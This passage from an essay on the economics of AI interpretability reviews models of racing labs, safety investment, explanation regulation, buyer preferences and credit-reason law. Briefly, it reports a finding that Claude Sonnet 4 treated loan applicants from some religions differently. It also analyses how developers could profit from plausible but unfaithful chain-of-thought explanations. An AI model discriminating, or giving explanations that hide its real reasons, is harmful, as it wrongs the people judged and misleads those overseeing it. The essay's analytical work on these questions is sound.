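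In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all teams suffer if the winner causes a disaster. This shared danger restrains them only partly, as the two-developer example can show. In the version without shared tools, if each opaque model causes accidents with an expected cost of 10, split equally between the two developers, two opaque developers earn 40 each. A lone adopter earns 39 and its rival 55, while two adopters still earn 54 each. Staying opaque is still better, though by 1 instead of 6, because a developer that adopts prevents 10 of harm but receives only 5 of the benefit. If each developer had to pay for all the accidents its own model caused, both would adopt. Adopting would earn a developer 44 instead of 40 if its rival stayed opaque, and 54 instead of 50 if its rival adopted.

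Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effect of shared danger from the effect of competing for a prize. Gan's labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan asks how large a monthly reduction in hazard (roughly, the chance of catastrophe) a lab would require before accepting another month's delay. Under a common rule that binds every lab, the answer is the monthly discount rate, *r*. For a lab in a race it is

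*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how much an earlier finish improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is *Nr* because each lab counts only one *N*th of the hazard it creates. With three labs and Gan's illustrative figures, the threshold is 0.25% a month under the common rule and 8.3% in a race. Shared danger accounts for 0.5 points of the difference and the contest for 7.5. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6% under the common rule.

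These figures describe a scenario, and Gan does not present them as forecasts. Gan set *κ* so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and this assumption largely determines how much the contest contributes. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Starting from 25% instead lowers the racing threshold to 1.7% a month, still about seven times the threshold under the common rule.

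Gan finds that when one lab slows alone to the pace that a common rule would set for all three, its two rivals reduce their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The industry gets only 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring. A developer that used extra computing power to make its models interpretable would also slow itself down, and its rivals might likewise slow down only partly.

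Labs in Gan's model also race faster when safety research becomes more productive, and interpretable models might well have that effect. If a month of safety research yields 25% more knowledge, the risk at the original pace falls from 75% to 63%. But the labs speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic, concluding that a shared catastrophe does not deter racing however large it is. A loss that falls equally on the leader and the follower does not affect which position a company prefers. In the same way, subtracting 30 from every entry in the table above would leave both developers' best choices unchanged. The result depends on the strong assumption that a company cannot make the catastrophe less likely by waiting, because its rival will go ahead anyway. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner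 and Moon (2025), in which the players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the danger outweighs the advantage of moving first, and the prisoner's dilemma turns into a coordination game like the one with shared tools. Together, the two models suggest that developers would find it easier to agree on interpretable designs before opaque reasoning gives any of them a lead.

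Researchers also disagree about secrecy. According to Gan, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that two firms struggle more to keep to a slow pace when they can hide their capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases the danger. The findings probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other over time, so each can hold back as long as it sees the other doing the same.

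*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind, and varied the maximum risk across three treatments. The state of the race explained participants' choices better than the level of risk or their own attitude to risk did. Volunteers in a game may behave differently from the board of an AI company, but the result suggests that a developer would be most tempted to abandon an interpretable design after a rival had pulled ahead, even if the danger had not changed.

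### Firms that buy a model and compete with it

Many companies that use AI are downstream firms, which build products on a model bought from another company. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a market where one provider sells a language model to several competing downstream firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency that has such an accident loses reputation or pays a penalty. Tsoy assumes that the provider does not suffer directly, because customers and regulators can't easily hold it responsible for what the agencies do with its model.

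The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides how much further safety training to do with its own data, and finally chooses how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* is the extra cost of accidents with very little safety training. The firm trains on *k* examples of its own, and the provider trains on *n*. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's examples carry over to the firm's work, and *β* determines how quickly more examples reduce accidents.

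Tsoy finds that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, and some of its new customers come from other agencies. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but the industry as a whole has gained nothing from their move. Tsoy's formulas allow one to calculate the size of this effect. With *m* firms and a similarity *γ* between their products (0 for unrelated products and 1 for identical ones), a firm's own profit is

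(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*)

times as sensitive to its costs as the industry's profit is. For five firms with a similarity of 0.8, this ratio is about 3.7. If *β* is 1, each firm brings its model up to about 1.9 times as much safety training as would be best for the industry's profit.

That does not mean the firms spend too much from society's point of view, because Tsoy's main comparison leaves out harm to consumers. More competition also does not always lead to more safety. Each extra firm takes some of the others' sales, so they each gain less from cutting accident costs and do less safety training.

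The provider has less incentive to do safety training than would be best for the industry. Its training helps every firm that uses the model, but it benefits only through fees, which bargaining limits to part of each firm's gain. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, the provider and each firm have equal bargaining power, and *ρ* is one half. As long as the firms also do some training themselves, the provider does only a quarter as much as would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would jointly be willing to pay for more, but they bargain one at a time, after the provider has invested, so nobody makes that offer.

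The provider's incentive to use an interpretable design matters more than the firms', since the provider chooses the architecture. A travel agency can collect examples of bad legal advice and train the model to avoid them, but it can't make an opaque model interpretable. It could buy from a different provider, and Tsoy extends the analysis to a market with several providers. In that extension, competition lowers fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety, but the providers don't compete on capability.

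### Explanations for consumers and auditors

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model two firms that compete on price, quality and how fully they explain their AI's decisions. A customer's satisfaction with a firm depends on

*θq* − *p* − *t*(1 − *ξ*)*d*

where *q* is the product's quality, *θ* is how much the customer cares about quality, and *p* is the price. The last term is the annoyance of a poor explanation. It depends on *d*, the distance between the kind of explanation the customer wants and the kind the firm gives, and on *t*, how much such a mismatch bothers customers. The level of explanation, *ξ*, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). One lender might explain rejections by listing the factors that counted against the applicant, and another by stating what salary would have been enough.

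If the law requires both firms to explain everything, *ξ* is 1 and the last term disappears. Customers then have no reason to prefer one firm's style of explanation, so the firms lose one way to differentiate themselves and must compete harder on price. If customers care a great deal about explanations, both firms may make losses and leave the market, and their customers lose the product. The paper's title refers to this harm, which is a fairly special case. Mohammadi and colleagues also find that requiring explanations generally makes society better off, provided the regulator often accepts less than full explanation.

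Their results for unregulated firms are more relevant to voluntary adoption. If the firms explain in different ways and customers choose mainly on explanations, both firms choose

*ξ* = 1 − 1/(36*βt*)

where *β* is now the cost of producing quality. If *βt* is 0.5, each firm explains about 94% and withholds the rest, although explaining it would cost nothing. A little obscurity keeps the two products different and so protects both firms' prices. If customers choose mainly on quality, both firms will offer explanations at the level a regulator recommends, even without an obligation. Neither profits from this, since both earn the same as they would if neither explained anything, but a firm that stopped on its own would lose customers. In that case, competition pushes firms towards openness.

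Mohammadi and colleagues discuss post-hoc explanations, which firms can produce with free software and without changing the model, whereas an interpretable design would change the product itself.

A firm may also prefer an opaque model because it makes wrongdoing harder to prove. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model a single firm and a regulator, with no competitors. The firm's algorithm may do something harmful, such as discriminate. The firm chooses how explainable to make it (*x*) and how much effort to put into preventing misconduct, which determines the probability *p* that there is none. It tries to minimise

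*C*(*x*) + *Ψ*(*x*, *p*) + (1 − *p*)*mη*(*x*)*F*

The first term is the cost of explainability, which can include lost accuracy. The second is the cost of preventing misconduct, which falls as the algorithm becomes easier to understand. The third is the expected fine, which is the fine (*F*) multiplied by the probability of misconduct, the probability of an audit (*m*), and the probability that an audit detects the misconduct (*η*).

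Explainability lowers the cost of a firm's internal checks but may raise its expected fines. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20%, the chance of an audit is 50%, and the fine is $100 million. If an audit detects misconduct in an opaque model 20% of the time, the expected fine is $2 million. If it detects misconduct in an explainable model 90% of the time, the expected fine is $9 million. If the chance of misconduct is the same for both models, the explainable one has to save the firm more than $7 million in internal checks to be worth adopting, even if it is just as accurate.

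Lambin and Raizonville conclude that audits encourage explainability when they work about equally well on any model. When audits work much better on explainable models, firms may deliberately make their algorithms more obscure. Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can help or hurt. A regulator may audit an explainable algorithm less often because it trusts the firm to have checked it, or more often because the audit is more likely to succeed. If auditors can find nothing in the original model, the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance. Lambin and Raizonville think this partly explains why so many algorithms in use are opaque. Large language models may be nearly this hard to audit.

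### Adding a loss of capability

Tsoy, like Mohammadi and colleagues, assumes no loss of capability, which is the drawback that matters most for language models. In Tsoy's model, safety training never makes the product less useful. Mohammadi and colleagues, citing Rudin, assume that a firm can explain its decisions without losing accuracy. That is reasonable for the loan data that Rudin studied, but not for designs like the weight-sparse transformer.

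With such a cost added to Tsoy's model, competition can slow the adoption of interpretable models as well as speed it up. Suppose an interpretable chatbot saves a travel agency $2 a booking in accidents but requires an extra $1 of staff time because it is less capable. The agency's costs fall by $1 a booking, and it can take customers from its rivals as before. If the extra staff time costs $3, the agency's costs rise by $1 and it loses customers to its rivals. Firms in the model respond to their total costs whatever the cause, so the ratio of 3.7 applies to losses as well as gains. Strong competition among downstream firms would therefore speed up the adoption of interpretable models for work where they give up little capability, and drive them out of work where they give up a lot.

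In Mohammadi and colleagues' duopoly model, the same change could split the market. Suppose one firm sells a fully explained product whose quality is lower by Δ, and the other sells an unexplained product at the same price. A customer for whom *θ* and *d* are both one half gains *t*/2 from the explanations and loses Δ/2 in quality, so prefers the explained product if *t* is greater than Δ. Customers who care more about quality would buy the unexplained product, and those who care more about explanations would buy the explained one. The size of each group depends on what real buyers want, and there is some survey evidence on this.

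A less capable model doesn't necessarily lose sales in proportion. In *A Market for Accuracy*, Einav and Rosenfeld (2025) study a market in which each customer picks at random among the providers whose predictions are right for them. Suppose two firms sell identical opaque models that are right for 90% of customers, so each firm serves 45%. One firm then switches to an interpretable model that is right for only 85%, including 5% for whom the opaque model is wrong. Both models are right for 80% of customers, and half of these choose the interpretable one. The 5% for whom only the interpretable model is right also choose it, so the firm still serves 45%. Its rival rises to 50%, in line with Einav and Rosenfeld's result that the more accurate of two different models wins the larger share. But if the interpretable model were right for 85% and corrected none of the opaque model's mistakes, the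 firm's share would fall to 42.5%.

Einav and Rosenfeld found in experiments that firms often gained by giving up some accuracy to be right where others were wrong. An interpretable model benefits from this only if it makes different mistakes from its competitors. An expert-designed points sheet might do so. A language model with a concept layer probably makes many of the same mistakes as its opaque rivals, plus a few of its own, because it is built on the same kind of transformer and trained on similar text. Customers in the experiments also know which predictions are right and never compare prices, both of which are rare in practice.

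### Do unreliable products lose customers?

Developers have a commercial reason to make their models safe because customers stop buying products that fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption. A developer that expects to lose sales after an accident will spend money to prevent one, and if it can do so more cheaply with an interpretable model, it needs no rule or agreement to adopt one. The best theoretical support for this reply to the market-failure argument comes from Tsoy's model, in which downstream firms face no regulation and still invest more than is good for their joint profits. In the two-developer example, the threat of lost trust would raise a lone adopter's private benefit, and the dilemma would disappear if that benefit rose from 4 to more than 10.

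This works best for failures that are frequent, easy to notice and harmful to the buyer. A travel agency soon learns that its chatbot is giving bad advice, but a bank might never learn that its model treats applicants from some religions differently, as Arcuschin and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4 did. The rejected applicants would suffer most of the harm. Buyers also have little chance to learn from very rare disasters, which Tsoy leaves out of the analysis.

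Customers who insist on reliability may still accept an opaque model. A developer can often reduce an opaque model's errors by making it more capable or testing it more thoroughly. If the interpretable model is less capable, it may well make more errors, and a buyer who compares only error rates will then choose the opaque one. Concern about reliability therefore favours interpretable designs mainly where reading the model reveals faults that testing would miss. For example, Gao and colleagues predicted from a circuit that their model would close long lists incorrectly.

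Developers also partly share customers' trust. A widely reported accident at one company may make customers wary of AI in general, so the company responsible bears only part of the lost sales, just as each developer in the example bore only half the losses from its own accidents. A careful developer can also lose customers because of a rival's mistake. It could stand out by showing buyers that its model is easier to check, but only if they can tell a readable model from one that merely produces plausible explanations. Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, so a developer whose customers don't object to an opaque model will often face no other penalty for selling one.

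## Will customers give up performance or money for interpretability?

Most people say they want AI systems to explain their decisions, but few seem willing to give up much accuracy or money for explanations. The clearest exceptions are specialists who have to work with a model's output and defend it to colleagues. Much of this evidence comes from what people say they would choose (stated preferences). What they actually buy or do (revealed preferences) is harder to study because hardly anyone sells the same language model in both an interpretable and an opaque version.

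### What the public says

*Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2022) reports a choice experiment on personal AI assistants with more than 1,000 people in Germany. In a choice experiment, participants repeatedly choose between products that differ in several features, and researchers infer the value of each feature from what people give up to get it. For example, if people are evenly split between an assistant that explains itself for €3 a month and one that doesn't for €2, the explanations are worth about €1 a month to them. The participants valued explainability, but minor costs were enough to cancel that value. In a 2021 preprint, König and colleagues concluded that consumer demand would hardly bring about explainable AI and that regulation was necessary.

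In a similar experiment in Japan, consumers valued transparency in an AI assistant more than performance or sustainability, according to Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024). Asia Research News, which carried the same announcement, reports a sample of 833 adults. This result is compatible with the previous one, because a person can rank transparency first and still refuse to pay much for it. The ranking also depends on the options. If the best and worst assistants in an experiment perform almost equally well, performance will look unimportant.

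In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) directly tested how people weigh interpretability against accuracy, in seven studies with 2,475 participants. They first asked 170 Americans how important it was for AI to be explainable in each of twenty applications, even if it performed accurately. The median rating was 4 on a five-point scale, and medians for individual applications ranged from 2 for organising pictures to 5 for parole reviews. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68. Both groups rated explainability about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes applications than for low-stakes ones, and about 0.6 points higher where the AI allocated something scarce.

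High stakes and scarcity usually occur together, so Nussberger and colleagues wrote versions of five applications, such as allocating vaccines, in which the two varied independently. The 84 participants rated explainability 0.85 points more important when stakes were high and 0.49 points more important when resources were scarce. Another 261 participants rated the importance of explainability for models that were between 60% and 90% accurate. Accuracy made little difference, and the average rating never fell below 3.72.

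The answers changed when participants had to choose between accuracy and explainability. Nussberger and colleagues gave 112 people a slider with a completely accurate but unexplainable AI at one end and a completely explainable but inaccurate one at the other. On average, people favoured accuracy, and they did so more strongly when stakes were high or resources scarce, even though these were the conditions in which they most wanted an explanation. A larger study of 1,344 Americans also found that people favoured accuracy overall, but the effects of stakes and scarcity were extremely small (0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations).

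The lean toward accuracy was modest. In both studies the average rating was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference, so many individual ratings probably favoured interpretability, and a developer could perhaps sell to the minority who gave them. The slider offered an extreme trade, so it can't show whether people would accept a model that is right 88% of the time instead of 90%, which is closer to the choice a buyer of a points sheet might face. Nussberger and colleagues concede that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made it sound more important.

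Participants read that an AI is explainable if someone can explain its decisions in non-technical terms. A post-hoc explanation might well satisfy them, so a company could meet much of the demand for explainability without giving up its opaque model.

### People who choose or use a model at work

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025), 468 online participants imagined being employees choosing an AI system for their organisation. Each participant chose between more accurate and more transparent systems for use in medicine, hiring, finance or law. Participants favoured accuracy more in medicine than in the other fields. Making them accountable for justifying the decision did not change their choices, and neither did describing performance as an error rate instead of an accuracy rate. An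 imagined duty to justify a decision is probably weaker than a real one, but the result gives little support to the idea that accountability alone will lead customers to choose interpretable models.

Specialists doing their own work, by contrast, mostly chose simpler methods over a more accurate one. *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models* (Hammann and Wouters, 2025) studied cost experts at a German car manufacturer, who estimate what a product will cost while engineers are still designing it. The experts considered three methods for several variations of a realistic estimation task. Gradient boosted regression, which combines many small decision trees, was accurate but hard to explain. The two simpler methods were linear regression, which adds up weighted features of the product, and case-based reasoning, which starts from similar past products. The experts preferred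 gradient boosted regression in only a few situations.

Hammann and Wouters attribute this to task uncertainty, the gap between the information a task requires and the information available. An expert who is missing information wants to question the model, for example by changing an assumption or asking why the estimate differs from the cost of last year's product. She also has to discuss the result with engineers and managers. Greater accuracy may matter less to her, because an estimate based on an unfinished design will be rough whatever the method.

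The experts' answers partly fit this account. Explainability mattered relatively more when the project was unpredictable, the estimate covered a complete product, the gap between expected and target cost was large, or development was at an early stage. Hammann and Wouters had also expected the availability of a predecessor product to matter, but they do not report it as important. They measured the experts' priorities directly and indirectly, and the two measures disagreed, so they advise caution with the indirect one. All the experts worked for one company. Still, this is the best evidence that some professional users will accept lower accuracy for a model that is interpretable by design.

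Cost experts probably answered differently from the public because they can do more with the reasons. An expert can combine them with her own knowledge to correct the estimate. A person waiting for a vaccine can do little with an explanation except complain, so they may reasonably care more about whether the decision is right.

### Declining a free explanation

Chan's loan experiments come closer to revealed preference, because participants' choices could decide real loans. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people acted as loan officers for a private American lender. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that there were 2,512 participants. They considered pairs of unemployed borrowers who each wanted $10,000. An AI estimated the chance of default at less than 10% for one borrower and more than 90% for the other. Participants could follow the AI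 and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both.

In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, many participants could ask to see the AI's prediction, an explanation of it, or both before deciding. About 80% asked for the prediction, but only about 45% asked for the explanation. The explanations were post-hoc and used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each fact about a borrower contributed to the prediction.

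Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's summary, *Preference for explainable AI*. Participants with the repayment bonus asked for predictions more often but were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations. This gap was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to fairness, and it almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. In Chan's 2025 registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, the arbitrary detail was whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even.

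Participants apparently avoided the explanation because it might have made the profitable choice uncomfortable. Those who learned that the AI had counted race and gender against a borrower were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Because a bank's profits depend on repayment, it is in much the same position as the participants with the repayment bonus. It can decline to request a post-hoc explanation, but if it used a points sheet, it would have to see any line for race. For such a buyer, interpretability may have negative value, unless the law demands reasons or outsiders punish ignorance. Chan found some sign of such punishment. When other participants could penalise the loan officers, they imposed penalties 51% higher on those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had influenced the AI.

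Chan also tested whether people recognise a useful explanation when fairness isn't at issue. Chan (2025) registered this experiment as *Value of AI Explanations*, with a planned sample of 1,000. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The AI rated the borrower high-risk, and participants could bid for one line naming the main reason. Anyone who bid at least a randomly drawn price bought the explanation at that price, so nobody could gain by bidding less than it was worth to them.

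After a first round of bids for the explanation, Chan told participants that the borrower, who had been out of work for two years, had spent the time on an accredited training programme and had not been dismissed. Bids then fell by 25.6%, although this news should have made the explanation more valuable. Before the news, a participant who trusted the AI would have predicted default whatever reason the explanation gave. Afterwards, if the employment gap was the main reason for the rating, the AI had probably misjudged the borrower, and if something else was, the rating still stood. Bids rose by 23.7% among participants who first went through a short guide to this reasoning.

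Buyers may therefore undervalue interpretability even when it would help them make money. A developer could teach its customers how to use the reasons a model gives, but some of them might then buy from a rival.

### Employees with a reputation to protect

A company that buys a model also has to get its staff to use it, and showing them the model's reasons can make that harder. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) mathematically models an employee who makes an initial judgement and then learns that an AI disagrees. The paper calls the disagreement an attention difference if the AI noticed something the employee missed, and a comprehension difference if both noticed the same things but interpreted them differently. An interpretable AI shows the employee which kind it is, while an opaque one gives only its recommendation.

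Suppose a skilled doctor thinks a scan is healthy and an AI reports cancer. In this example, with invented figures, the chance of cancer is 80% if the AI found a spot she overlooked, but only 40% if she saw the same spot and considered it harmless. An interpretable AI lets her tell which case she is in, so she changes her mind about the spot she overlooked and keeps to her judgement about the one she saw. With an opaque AI, she can't tell the cases apart. If they are equally common, the chance of cancer is 60%, so she follows the opaque AI every time, which is more often than she would follow the interpretable one.

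This alone would make her less accurate, because she would defer to the AI even when she was probably right. The result can change if the hospital judges doctors by whether they defer to the AI. Suppose that for a less skilled doctor, the chance of cancer is 60% even when both have seen the spot. She ought to follow the AI, but skilled doctors overrule it in these cases, so she overrules it too, to avoid revealing that she is less skilled. If the AI is opaque, the skilled doctors follow it, and she can do the same without harming her reputation. When the disagreement is over interpretation, the opaque AI lowers the skilled doctors' accuracy from 60% to 40% and raises the less skilled doctors' from 40% to 60%. The hospital therefore makes fewer errors overall with the opaque AI if more than half of its doctors are less skilled.

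Li and colleagues add that an opaque AI can encourage staff to gather more evidence, for example by running another test, because they can't settle a disagreement by looking at the AI's reasons. An employer might therefore prefer an opaque model even if an interpretable one were equally accurate and cost the same.

The theory applies best where managers see whether an employee followed the AI but not why. The German cost experts had to explain their estimates to colleagues, and an employee in that position gains little from a recommendation she can't defend.

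### What business buyers pay for

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) analyses businesses' purchases of language models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. The data cover price, speed and benchmark scores but not interpretability, so they show what an interpretable model would have to compete with, but not whether customers would give up performance or money for interpretability.

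Many buyers don't demand the most capable model. On a benchmark index used by Demirer and colleagues, the best model in December 2025 scored above 0.7, but even the model at the 90th percentile of use scored only about 0.6. The models used for programming averaged 0.51, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. Buyers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation but $0.16 for legal work, where one might expect them to pay extra for a model whose reasons they could check.

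This is encouraging for a developer whose interpretable model is slightly less capable, but those buyers accepted lower capability in exchange for a lower price, and an interpretable language model is likely to be less capable, more expensive, or both. Demirer and colleagues estimated how sales respond to price by comparing companies that host the same open model (one whose weights anyone can download). A 10% higher price was associated with about 10% fewer tokens sold. If the same relationship held for larger differences, a developer that tripled its price to pay for longer, more readable reasoning would lose about 70% of its volume. This extrapolation is rough, partly because OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts.

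Readable reasoning also takes time, and buyers care about delays. Demirer and colleagues estimate that doubling the wait for the first token is associated with about 9% fewer tokens sold. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that 77.1% of the default settings for choosing a host prioritize performance, such as speed, over the lowest price. That is a share of settings, not requests, so a few heavy users could still be buying mainly on price.

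Buyers sometimes pay for qualities that benchmarks don't measure. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost almost 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, yet closed models kept most of the market in 2025. They suggest that the benchmarks may not capture real differences in capability, or that buyers may distrust open models because of weaker reputations, privacy concerns or poorer customer support. An interpretable model could in principle earn a similar premium if buyers considered it more dependable.

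Such a premium can shrink quickly. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites an estimate that closed models handled roughly 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, although open models reached about 90% of their performance at a much lower price. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers handled only 23% of tokens. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one includes closed models from every developer. Demirer and colleagues also put the open share as high as 45% in August 2025. Still, the change is large enough to suggest that many buyers will leave a trusted supplier for a much cheaper one.

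Some of those buyers may have wanted transparency. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz of more than 100 trillion tokens, lists transparency among the attractions of open models, along with cost and customisation. The study's records show which models people used but not why. Open weights also don't make a model interpretable, since someone can download all the weights and still not understand how the model works.

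The OpenRouter evidence leaves out the buyers most likely to want interpretability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that OpenRouter's customers are software developers who want the freedom to switch, and that large companies with negotiated contracts are absent. A bank that asks its supplier for an audit trail would probably negotiate such a contract. The Azure data probably include more established companies, but most of the companies in the data used only one model in a given month, and most of the rest sent over 90% of their work to one model. A developer hoping to sell an interpretable model only for audited tasks would have to persuade these companies to maintain a second model.

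### Readable reasoning as a way to fix errors

Customers may buy a model with readable reasoning because it is easier to use. Suppose a programmer's model keeps failing at one step of a task. If the developer hides the chain of thought, she can only reword her request and try again. If she can read it, she may see that the model misapplied an instruction or stopped before working through every case, and she can correct the problem in minutes. She gets more work done with the readable model, even if an opaque rival scores higher on benchmarks. Since benchmarks measure a model working alone, they may overstate how much performance this kind of customer gives up for interpretability.

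If many customers work this way, developers would have a commercial reason to keep reasoning readable, and the habit might last after models no longer needed the help. The argument fits the behaviour of the German cost experts, who also wanted to question and correct a model. But the argument depends on the user knowing something the model doesn't, which becomes less likely as models improve. It also depends on somebody reading the reasoning. A company that runs thousands of agents overnight may check only whether the finished software passes its tests. Most consumers probably never debug anything or open the chain of thought, so they may not miss it if it becomes unreadable.

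A programmer who debugs with a model's chain of thought finds out faster than most other customers whether it is accurate. If it misrepresents the cause of an error, her correction fails, and after enough failures she will stop trusting that model.

### When buyers can't check what they are buying

Customers who want explanations may not be able to tell whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the model's actual reasons. A loan applicant who is told that her debts were too high will probably find that convincing whether or not the model used her religion. Explanations can mislead experienced professionals too. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that researchers studied 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals and found that AI systems that explain their reasoning may lead people to worse decisions than systems that only make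 a recommendation. A buyer who judges explanations by how persuasive they are could therefore pay more for a worse product.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how a market can shrink or even collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. A used-car buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one will offer a price that reflects the average. That is less than a good car is worth, so owners of good cars withdraw them from sale. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw. In the extreme case nothing sells, even though some buyers would pay a fair price for a good car.

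The same could happen to faithful explanations. Suppose a faithful explanation is worth $20 a month to a customer and costs the developer $12 to provide, while a merely plausible one is worth nothing and costs nothing. If half the models on sale give faithful explanations and customers can't tell which, they will pay $10 extra for any model that explains itself. A developer then loses $2 a month per customer by providing faithful explanations and gains $10 by providing plausible ones. Even if three-quarters of the models were faithful and customers paid $15, each developer could save $12 by switching to plausible explanations. As developers switch, the premium falls towards zero, and customers lose a product they valued at more than it cost to provide. The incentive is worse than in Akerlof's basic example, because a developer can save money by choosing the worse design, while the owner of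 a good car can't save money by making it bad.

How far this applies depends on the kind of model. A bank can check a points sheet by adding up the points, so the seller can't hide how the score is calculated. A customer with full access to a model like Steerling-8B could confirm that a labelled concept affects the output, but could not easily check whether the concept also carries hidden information. Most customers see only the text of a chain of thought, not the computation behind it. Buyers can therefore most easily reward interpretability in small models for tabular data, where they give up the least to get it.

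Akerlof suggested guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies when buyers can't judge quality. Independent ratings, such as crash tests for cars and hygiene grades for restaurants, can also help. A developer could promise to compensate customers if an audit found that its model's chain of thought left out the real reasons for an answer. This promise would cost a dishonest developer more than an honest one. But the auditor would need a way to compare the chain of thought with the model's computation, and nobody has one yet.

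## Which industries already use interpretable models, and why?

Lenders and hospitals already use many interpretable models, mostly on tabular data, where these models give up little accuracy. In both industries, someone has to act on a score or justify it, such as a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor or a loan officer explaining a refusal. Lenders also have a legal reason, because American and European rules entitle refused applicants to an explanation. But lenders can usually comply by using a post-hoc method to explain an opaque model, so these rules don't necessarily create demand for interpretable ones.

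### The duty to give reasons

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the specific main reasons, so a lender can't simply tell an applicant that she fell short of the qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually used. But more than four reasons are unlikely to help, according to the commentary, and a lender can give a reason such as "length of employment" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

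In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied this duty to AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* took the position that a lender must give specific reasons however complex its algorithm is. The CFPB came close to recommending interpretable models when it warned in a footnote that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders might be unable to check the approximation if the model was hard to interpret. In a second circular, the agency told lenders not to pick a phrase from the regulation's sample form unless it reflected the real reason.

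The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The Act and the regulation remain in force, and NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. The agency amended Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* affects lenders' duty to give reasons for refusals. However, the federal regulator no longer presses lenders to verify those reasons.

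One of the three changes does weaken the case for interpretable models. On 21 July 2026, Regulation B stopped covering disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a policy that looks neutral, so lenders have less reason to find out whether their opaque models are inferring race from other facts. But states and private plaintiffs can still sue. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* mentions a settlement between Massachusetts and a student lender, partly over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

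### One refusal, two models

Most lenders' scorecards have more lines than the points sheet described earlier, and they usually award points for good signs. Suppose an applicant scores 88 where the pass mark is 100. To choose which reasons to give for rejecting her, the bank can compare her points on each line with the average for applicants who only just passed, a method from the commentary on Regulation B.

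| Line on the scorecard | Her points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Debts compared with income | 25 | 27 | 2 |
| Length of credit history | 33 | 30 | None |

The bank's letter gives payment history and time in current job as the main reasons. An auditor can check the letter against the scorecard, the application and the averages.

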